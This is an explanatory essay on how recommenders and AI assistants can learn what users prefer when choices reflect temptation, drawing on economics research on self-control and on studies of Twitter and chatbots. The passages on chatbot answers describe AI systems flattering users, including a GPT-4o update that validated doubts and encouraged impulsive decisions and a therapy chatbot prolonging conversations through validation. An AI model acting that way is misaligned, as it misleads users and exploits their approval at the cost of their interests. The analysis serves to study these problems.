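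Moreish content isn't always bad for the user. If items that hook the user are also better, so that u = 3 + 2p, the value of a visit rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 1/2. The value then falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.88, where engagement is again highest.

Engagement can mislead even when nobody is tempted. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it has either a higher p or both a higher q and a lower u. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. With p = 0, a user might get a net value of 4 from two items worth 3 each, or 2 from four items worth 1.5 each. The user would choose the short version if they could, but the platform shows them only one of the two and counts the items. Comparing those counts wrongly treats behaviour on two separate menus as a choice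 between them.

The model also suggests that long menus may be bad for users. In a version where users pick from several previews, they scan the previews in random order and click on the first that tempts them. If each preview has a 10% chance of tempting the user, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. A longer menu therefore gives the deliberate self a better selection but fewer chances to choose from it. The number of previews that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where it is lower.

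### What surveys and return visits add

Surveys can distinguish the two users whose visits looked identical. Suppose the platform asks users after each visit how worthwhile it was, and their answers reflect the deliberate self's net value. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' formulas, a one-item visit is worth 2 to both users. A ten-item visit is worth 14.5 on average to the user with q = 3/4, who was probably still interested, and −1.5 to the user with p = 3/4, who was probably stuck. Platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to learn which kind of content a platform has, then deciding how far to trust its engagement data.

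A platform could also ask users how long they had meant to stay. The gap between the intended and actual length of the visit measures p. This gap would make a poor target, though, because people who never open the app have no gap.

Behaviour that the deliberate self controls can also help. Opening the app is a choice between menus, because the user could have spent the time on something else. Suppose half of a platform's users have alternatives worth 1 per item and the other half have alternatives worth 2, with u = 3 and q = 1/2 for everyone. At p = 0, all users visit and consume two items on average. At p = 3/5, the users with better alternatives stop visiting, and the rest consume 3.5 on average. A platform that measured only the length of visits would count the 75% increase as a success, even though total consumption has fallen by an eighth.

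Suggested breaks also provide evidence. Users who are still interested will carry on after a break, while those who were only hooked have a chance to leave. If many users leave right after a break, the content is probably moreish.

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Arpit Agarwal and colleagues (2024) build a recommender based on users' return visits. As Milli and colleagues describe it, the method models when users come back in order to judge whether recommendations match their more reflective preferences. It can separate these preferences from impulses because it assumes that instant gratification draws people back only for a short time, while real value has a lasting effect.

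Habits could undermine that assumption because they can last for weeks, as Allcott and colleagues found with phone use. If habit brought someone back to an app every evening for a month, those visits would look like a sign of lasting value. Return visits also mislead if users are naive about temptation, since diners who keep expecting to order salad will keep going back to the burger restaurant.

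### Separating enrichment from temptation with ratings

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, propose a way to recover what an item is really worth to a user. They call its inherent value *enrichment*, u, and its immediate appeal *temptation*, v. What the user picks depends on a choice score c, and how the user rates it afterwards depends on a rating score f. Both scores are weighted averages of u and v:

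$$c = \lambda_C\,u + (1-\lambda_C)\,v, \qquad f = \lambda_F\,u + (1-\lambda_F)\,v$$

They assume that λ_F is larger than λ_C, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. Ratings therefore provide a second equation with a different mix of the same two unknowns, which no number of extra choices could do. To remove v, multiply the equation for f by 1 − λ_C and the equation for c by 1 − λ_F, then subtract:

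$$u = \frac{(1-\lambda_C)\,f - (1-\lambda_F)\,c}{\lambda_F - \lambda_C}$$

For example, suppose λ_C = 1/4 and λ_F = 3/4, and a documentary has a choice score of 2 and a rating score of 6. Its enrichment is (0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 2)/0.5 = 8, and its temptation is 0.

The difficulty is that the formula needs the two weights, which the scores do not reveal. Compare the documentary with a thriller that the user both picks more readily and rates more highly. Keep λ_C at 1/4 and try two values of λ_F:

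| | Choice score c | Rating score f | u if λ_F = 3/4 | u if λ_F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Thriller | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 7 |

Both values fit the scores perfectly, but they imply different answers about which film does the user more good. If ratings reflect only enrichment, the thriller does more good. If a quarter of each rating reflects how gripping the film was, the thriller's rating is inflated and the documentary does more good.

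The data don't even show which of the two quantities is the enrichment, because swapping u and v everywhere and replacing each weight with one minus itself leaves every choice and rating unchanged. Only the assumption that λ_F exceeds λ_C rules out the swap. That assumption is plausible for a considered review, but less so for a "like" tapped while the video is still playing.

Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights and all the other numbers in their model at once, by finding the values that best fit the choices and ratings. They describe each user's tastes and each item with only a few numbers. This may rule out some pairs of weights, but their evidence that the method works comes from simulation. They also assume that the platform can convert ratings into rating scores, although two users who like an item equally may give it different ratings.

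Even with the right weights, the method can mistake disappointment for temptation. People choose a film before they have seen it and rate it afterwards. Suppose a misleading trailer leads a user to give a dull film a choice score of 6, and the user then rates it 2. With weights of 1/4 and 3/4, the formula gives u = 0 and v = 8, so the film looks like a powerful temptation. But the user had the wrong information and would have skipped the film if the trailer had been accurate. It would help to ask for ratings of films that people had already seen when they chose them, because they knew what they were choosing.

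### Recommending with temptation in mind

Knowing u is not enough to make good recommendations, because people don't always watch what a system recommends. One of the paper's authors ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and then saw the film on a 15-hour flight. Anwar and colleagues therefore recommend the item that leads to the highest expected enrichment once the user has chosen between it and whatever else they could do.

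Suppose the alternative is online gambling, with a choice score of 4 and an enrichment of 1. If the system recommends the documentary (c = 2, u = 8), the user gambles and gets 1. If it recommends the thriller (c = 6, u = 7.5), the user watches it and gets 7.5. Suppose instead that the user is a student whose alternative is revising for an exam, with the same choice score of 4 but an enrichment of 10. If the system recommends the thriller, the student watches it instead of revising and gets 7.5 rather than 10, so the system should recommend the documentary, which the student will ignore. Adding the thriller to the student's options would do harm, just as adding a burger does for diner B.

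Anwar and colleagues tested this strategy on 1,000 simulated users with 250 items and 100 outside options. The most common values of λ_C and λ_F were about 0.25 and 0.75. Users first received 25 rounds of random recommendations, then 50 rounds in which an algorithm picked 15 items at a time. The new strategy produced more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation alone or enrichment alone, both when the platform knew everyone's utilities and when it had to estimate them.

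Among the rival methods, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings or even by true enrichment when the platform's items were more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, because it kept users away from those worse alternatives. So optimising for clicks can be the better choice, depending on what users would otherwise do. A platform's own data doesn't show this, so Anwar and colleagues propose asking users in short surveys.

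They also used MovieLens, which has 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It doesn't record which films a system recommended or which people then picked, so they constructed that record. They assumed people watched films in the order they rated them, worked out what a ratings-based recommender would have suggested at each point, and treated films outside their sample as outside options. They then assumed that λ_F = 1, fitted their model, and simulated 50 rounds of viewing by users who behaved as the fitted model predicted. Their strategy again did better than recommending by ratings or by clicks.

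Anwar and colleagues present this as proof that the method works for real users and real films. That claim seems too strong, because no real user saw the recommendations, and setting λ_F to 1 makes enrichment equal to the rating score by assumption. The simulated users in both tests behave as the model assumes, so the results show that the strategy works if the model is right.

Better evidence would come from users who reveal a plan before they choose. Anwar and colleagues cite a study by Milkman and others that compared the order in which customers of an online DVD service rented films with the order in which they returned them. Adding a film to the rental queue is close to a first-stage choice, and the customers' viewing did not match their queues.

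### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

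The chronological feed is a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. Following an account is a choice about one's later menu, so differences between the feeds show what the algorithm adds to that choice. These are the average differences, measured in standard deviations of the chronological feed:

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
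| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

Readers reported feeling happier with the engagement-ranking algorithm, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, reasoning that people return to a site that makes them feel good. Readers also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm.

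The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the collected tweets they said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's views. Nobody has used this feed, so it is unknown how people would behave with it or whether they would keep it.

This is good evidence that the algorithm does not give people the political tweets they say they want, but weaker evidence of temptation. A user may open a thread because they can't tell in advance that it will only annoy them, whereas survey participants had already read the tweet when they said whether they wanted more like it. Participants may also have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy a fight. Diner B is more like a user who knows a thread will make them angry, would rather not have seen it in the feed, and opens it anyway.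 A platform could find such users by letting people filter out angry tweets a day in advance and seeing who does.

### What it costs to steer an algorithm

Users who know that their clicks shape the feed can choose their clicks with that in mind, as B did when today's order also fixed tomorrow's lunch. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort.

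In the model, a deliberate self decides whether to start an item, and an impulsive self determines how long the user stays with it. Suppose a user spends an average of 20 minutes on a clip and 10 on a lecture, but gets a reward of 8 from the clip and 10 from the lecture. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will show clips to anyone who always accepts them. To get lectures instead, the user has to refuse clips more than half the time, giving up a reward of 8 with each refusal.

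If most other users like clips, the algorithm starts out expecting this one to like them too. Refusing then pays off only for users who look far enough ahead. With r(a) for the reward from the tempting item and r(b) for the reward from the better one, they have to plan over more than

$$\frac{r(b)}{r(b) - r(a)}$$

recommendations, which here is 10/2 = 5. If clips were worth 9.5 instead of 8, it would be 20. Users who fall short of the threshold accept every clip, and the algorithm goes on supplying them.

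Shirali finds that a small, mildly annoying button for showing disinterest lowers the threshold. If pressing it lowers the user's utility by 1, the threshold in this example falls from 5 to 3.5. With the button, the user can watch almost half of the clips and still signal a dislike of them, so the user gives up fewer rewards to be understood.

These results assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of their behavior. They also assume that the deliberate self can always refuse to start. Someone who can't resist opening the first clip can't send the signal, so the algorithm can't distinguish them from a person who loves clips.

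### Comparisons between chatbot answers

One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. Developers mostly train chatbots on comparisons between answers, using the Bradley–Terry model described earlier. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that such comparisons identify only differences in reward, and only among the kinds of answers that people have compared. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question doesn't change which answers the model predicts people will choose.

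Suppose people pick a flattering answer over a candid one 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the flattering answer a reward that is higher by 1. People's choices would be the same whether the flattering answer was better for them by 1, with no temptation involved, or worse for them by 2 but more tempting by 3.

The developer next trains the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Rawat gives the ideal result. If π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, and η is the strength of the penalty, the new probability is

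$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\eta}$$

If the original model gave the flattering and candid answers equally often, training with η = 1/4 raises the odds of flattery to e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so the chatbot flatters 98% of the time. Although 27% of the votes favoured the candid answer, users almost always get the flattering one, and they usually see only one answer. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but fits the same comparisons.

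The choice of who makes the comparisons also matters. Rawat points out that when votes from many people are pooled into a single score, the score depends on who voted and how the developer sampled them. A paid rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question has little reason to be tempted by praise for the stranger. The rater may still be misinformed, for example by a confident answer that is too hard to check. A user who rates an answer about their own poem or marriage can be both tempted and misinformed.

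### Users who prefer flattery

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, the few users who tried the new version had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

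At least three kinds of users might approve of the chatbot's praise. Some may enjoy compliments and see nothing wrong with them, as diner A enjoys burgers. Others may know that the praise is empty and wish the chatbot wouldn't offer it, but still find it hard to vote against, as B would. A third group may believe the praise. Someone who thinks their business plan is brilliant has made a mistake about the plan, but a thumbs-up is a sensible response to what looks like good advice.

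A menu query can separate A from B, for example by offering a setting that switches flattery off starting tomorrow. But it would misclassify the believers as A. They think the praise is accurate, so they have no reason to switch it off and would look like A at both stages. Telling them that the praise is unfounded should change their votes, whereas B already knows this.

Two sets of experiments suggest that many users are believers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. People who yield to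 temptation against their better judgement would have less reason to trust what tempts them.

Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar for political topics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports experiments with more than 3,000 participants. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and saw those chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as biased. The agreeable chatbots' one-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme, while their validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Balanced facts might therefore correct people's beliefs without making a candid chatbot more pleasant to talk to.

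That remaining enjoyment could tempt people. To test for this, an experimenter could first show participants the same chatbot praising two opposite opinions, so that they no longer took its agreement as evidence. Participants would then choose a flattering or a candid chatbot for a conversation the next day, when some of them could choose again. If someone chose the candid chatbot in advance and then switched to the flattering one on the day, misinformation alone would not easily explain the switch.

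## Which ranking counts as the person's preference

Suppose an assistant has observed diner B's choices between every pair of menus and from every menu, including menus with a third dish that B can resist. It can infer both of B's utilities from these choices, and so predict that B would commit to salad in advance but order the burger at the table. The choices still don't determine which ranking the assistant should follow when it has to order B's lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a learner needs normative assumptions that behaviour can't supply, and the assistant needs one here even after it has correctly separated B's plan from B's craving.

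### The cooler ranking

Most people would probably say B really wants salad. Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, calls a person's view of what they should choose their *normative preference*. He argues that it is a better guide for policy than choice because it contains the criteria by which people judge their own welfare. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, commitment utility u represents this preference, and Noor reports that they interpret u as the person's view of their long-run self-interest.

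This works only if the person isn't already tempted when choosing the menu. Noor's dieter may find the thought of a burger at dinner so appealing that they choose the restaurant that serves burgers, even though they understand the value of avoiding it. Noor sees something similar in addiction treatment, where disulfiram for alcoholics and naltrexone for heroin users have limited success, mainly because patients who show a desire for the treatment don't keep to it.

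An observer relying on the dieter's choice of restaurant would conclude that burgers don't tempt them. Noor (2011), in *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, therefore proposes using choices between more distant rewards. In typical experiments, people choose $20 now over $30 in a month, but prefer $30 in two months to $20 in one. Noor attributes this reversal to distant temptations being easier to resist. An observer can ask about rewards further and further in the future, and take the ranking the answers converge to as the normative one.

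In one version of the model, each day of delay multiplies differences in u by a factor δ and differences in v by a smaller factor γ. A person choosing a meal t days ahead then maximises

$$\delta^t u(x) + \gamma^t v(x)$$

For B, u favours the salad by 3 and v favours the burger by 4. With δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.8 (values picked for illustration), B chooses as follows:

| Days until the meal | Salad's advantage from u | Burger's advantage from v | B picks |
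|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 | burger |
| 1 | 2.70 | 3.20 | burger |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.56 | burger |
| 3 | 2.19 | 2.05 | salad |

B's choice of restaurant changes at the same point. Because B always gives in to burgers, a menu with both dishes is just as good and as tempting as a menu with only the burger. One day ahead, B's menu preference is {burger} ∼ {salad, burger} ≻ {salad}, the same as A's. A learner that used only B's choice of restaurant for tomorrow would mistake B for A. To tell them apart, it would need a choice made at least three days ahead.

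Noor proves that in his model the ranking always approaches the one given by u. But we can treat that limit as the person's view of what to eat today only in a stationary setting, where people don't expect their tastes to change. Someone who expects to move somewhere hot next year might choose salads for next year without thinking they should eat salad now. We can use choice data to test part of the model. For example, once a delay has reversed someone's ranking of two meals, a longer delay must not reverse it back. But we can't tell from the data whether what fades with delay is a temptation or a pleasure that deserves some weight.

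Choosing in advance may not remove the influence of the moment, either. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon instead of just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. A longer delay might have helped, but a week did not stop hunger at the time of choosing from affecting the choice.

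### When the earlier view is the mistaken one

The snack experiment also raises doubt about whether the cooler choice is the better one. Perhaps hungry workers overrate Mars bars, or workers who have just had lunch can't imagine being hungry. Infante and colleagues point out that the inconsistency doesn't show which choice is more rational.

People also know less in advance than when the time comes to choose. Suppose a diner books a table at a salad bar in the morning, then unexpectedly spends three hours helping a neighbour move. By lunchtime the diner wants a burger, and would have planned for one if they had known about the move. Someone who foresaw such days might choose a restaurant that also serves burgers, but someone who didn't would choose a restaurant just as B does.

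Experience should make both kinds of mistake less likely. If B has eaten a hundred burger lunches and still books the salad bar, B presumably knows what hunger is like and how often plans change.

Experience helps less when the early choice reflects outside pressure. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but wants to be a painter. Suppose she enrolled on a law course that left no time for art, and painted instead of studying whenever a class was cancelled. The self-control model would attribute her choice of law to her commitment utility and her painting to her temptation utility. A system that took her commitment utility as her true preference would help her stop painting.

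Brown explains what went wrong using Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are spontaneous wants, and second-order desires, which are wants about which wants to have. The lawyer wants to practise law enough to turn up every day, but on reflection she doesn't endorse that want. B probably does endorse the plan to eat salad. So choices can look the same whether commitment utility matches a person's second-order desires, as it does for B, or opposes them, as it does for the lawyer.

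*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about people who put their careers before their relationships, since the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue that standard methods also fail when the act of choosing makes people feel guilty, proud or anxious, and that choices between menus don't solve the problem. A diner might avoid a burger restaurant out of shame because a relative would comment on it, but enjoy burgers without regret whenever the relative is away.

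### Preference as a summary of choice

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that standard welfare economics takes people's preferences as given, so they would not ask which ranking is B's real preference. They call recommending that someone change their preferences, or that an authority intervene on the person's behalf, "a form of social activism".

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, calls their essay the most infamous endorsement of the idea that preferences in economics are just patterns in choice. This idea concerns only the technical term "preference", so an economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind.

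On this view, the self-control model only summarises B's choices at the two stages. Saying that B is better off with the menu {salad} means only that B would choose it over {salad, burger}. The model includes no further fact about which dish is good for B.

Beck rejects the idea for two reasons that have little to do with temptation. First, choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado, an observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict badly. Second, economists use preferences to explain choices, which they couldn't do if preferences were only patterns of choice. *How mindless is standard economics really?* adds that standard economics contains claims that no general choice procedure can test, and so already relies on other evidence.

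A developer could still use "preference" in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense and accurately report that a system had learned its users' preferences. But that would be no reason to think that acting on those preferences would benefit the users, so the developer would need a separate justification for having the assistant order burgers.

### Comparisons on which all choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, also base welfare on choice alone, but seek a criterion that works when choices conflict. They describe a choice by the available options and its *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation, such as the time of choosing, that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to welfare. They say that x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P\* y, if the person never picks y when x is available. Before applying this criterion,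 the analyst may exclude some choices, such as those made in confusion.

This relation can never form a cycle. Suppose x P\* y, y P\* z and z P\* x, and the person is offered all three. They can't pick y when x is available, z when y is available, or x when z is available. But they have to pick something, so the cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P\* makes as many comparisons as possible without ranking another available option above one the person picked.

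P\* ranks the burger above the salad for diner A, who always ends up with the burger, and the salad above the burger for C and D, who always end up with the salad. B picks the salad in advance but the burger at the table, so P\* gives no ranking for B, and neither dish counts as an improvement on the other.

Adding more data can make P\* even less informative. Bernheim and Rangel treat a choice between menus as another way of choosing from everything on those menus. Dean's diner prefers salad to fish, both in advance and at the table. However, when choosing between {salad, burger} and {fish}, the diner picks {fish} to avoid ending up with the burger. That counts as picking fish when salad was available, so P\* no longer ranks salad above fish. (This example applies their definition to Dean's numbers and is not in their paper.)

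An analyst could avoid this by treating menus rather than dishes as the options. P\* would then rank {salad} above {salad, burger} for both B and D. But it would be based on B's advance choices and not on what B orders at the table, so the analyst would have decided in favour of salad by choosing how to describe the options.

Excluding choices has the same effect more openly. Dropping B's choices at the table gives salad P\* burger, and dropping the advance choices gives burger P\* salad. Bernheim and Rangel mention an argument for each exclusion. People choosing in advance are away from whatever makes them lose self-control, but they may be able to appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", and they prefer to keep both choices and accept the ambiguity unless someone can justify excluding one.

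Edelman and colleagues argue that this justification has to come from outside the theory of preferences, because the theory doesn't specify which conditions are ancillary. Platforms already make such judgements. Brown quotes a simplified formula for ranking posts that multiplies the predicted chance of a like by 1, of a comment by 3 and of a share by 10, then subtracts 10 times the chance that the post is clickbait. Likely clickbait therefore scores lower than it would if the formula used only users' predicted behaviour.

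### No inner ranking to recover

Infante and colleagues doubt that correcting people's errors would reveal what they truly prefer. They call this approach *preference purification* and argue that it assumes an *inner rational agent* with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions.

Their main example is Joe, who picks whichever of cream cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may have no rule for weighing one against the other. If so, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. He could invent a fixed preference to be consistent, but it would be hard to argue that Joe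 had held this preference all along.

Some economists might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective part of the mind that psychologists contrast with a fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues reply that the reflective part evolved later and seems mainly to help the automatic one with difficult problems. There is no obvious reason to expect the reflective part to produce a complete ranking of its own.

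The argument applies better to Joe than to B. Joe has no view about cake and fruit that his choices violate, whereas B acts on a view about burgers by choosing a restaurant without them. Infante and colleagues allow that two-system models may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. But the argument is still a good reason not to assume that everyone has a hidden u, because people whose choices fit the self-control formula perfectly may never have reasoned that way.

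Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use of such models, which they call *regularisation*. A doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor can fit a consistent model to those answers to reach a decision, without claiming that the patient had consistent underlying preferences.

### Asking the person

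If choices don't settle the question, the learner could ask B. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that choices provide too little information about what benefits people, and that economists should also use introspection and discussion. Asking would help with the lawyer, who could easily explain why she chose law, though her reasons are hard to infer from her timetable.

However, what people say also depends on the context. Infante and colleagues cite research by Schkade and Kahneman on *focusing illusions*, in which people judging their satisfaction with life give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about. Similarly, a diner asked about lunch right after a question about cholesterol may give too much weight to health, and the relative who makes someone choose salad can also make them say that they wanted it.

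Asking people what they prefer can even create the preference they report. Brown imagines that the lawyer became frustrated only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer, and that she came to endorse her wish to paint while thinking about her answer. Brown accepts that people partly construct their desires, but argues that doing this well still requires learning facts about themselves, and that other people can help. For example, a mother might ask a son who wants to be an oncologist how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month.

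Discussion is better than a rating scale at bringing out reasons. Edelman and colleagues complain that a preference ordering records what someone ranks higher but not why. "I feel ill all afternoon after a burger" and "my brother will laugh at me" could lead to the same choice of restaurant, but only the second would stop mattering if the brother moved away. A listener can also test reasons, for example by asking whether the diner really feels ill. The answers may still be biased, so a learner should treat them as evidence to compare with what the person does.

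### What a learning system would aim at

If Noor is right about which ranking matters, a lunch app that can hide burgers from B should learn u by asking about meals well in advance, then hide the burgers even if B protests at noon. That policy would serve B well, but applied to the lawyer, it would keep her away from her paints.

A system built on Gul and Pesendorfer's definition is meant to predict what people choose at both stages. It would predict that B will switch the block on if asked early enough and order a burger if not. The developer would have to decide whether to ask early, since the learned preferences would not settle that question.

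Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, the app would make only changes that no admissible choice contradicts. The developers could not justify hiding or promoting the burger for B unless they excluded some of B's choices and explained why. The criterion would protect users from a developer's theories about them but do little for users who want help.

Infante and colleagues want economists to think of public decision-makers as agents who act for citizens, not as planners who work out what is good for them. They note that people who know their choices depend on context may still want their agents to respect those choices. They also point to Sugden's *opportunity criterion*, which respects people's choices without referring to any preferences behind them. An app designed this way would let B switch the block on and off, and would use any estimate of u only to make suggestions. Brown starts instead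 from second-order desires but reaches a similar design. He argues that recommenders frustrate these desires by relying on uninformative behaviour. He therefore wants users to be able to control recommenders, and wants the systems to explain their recommendations so that users can learn something about themselves.

User control is not enough when B switches the block on at breakfast and asks the app to lift it at noon. Both instructions are B's, so respecting B's choices doesn't settle which one the app should obey. In the phone limits that Allcott and colleagues tested, changes took effect the next day, which favours the earlier instruction but lets people reconsider. That seems a sensible default for burgers, where a mistake affects only one lunch. The lawyer could use the same rule to remove a block on painting, but only if she came to think that the block was the mistake, rather than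 the painting.
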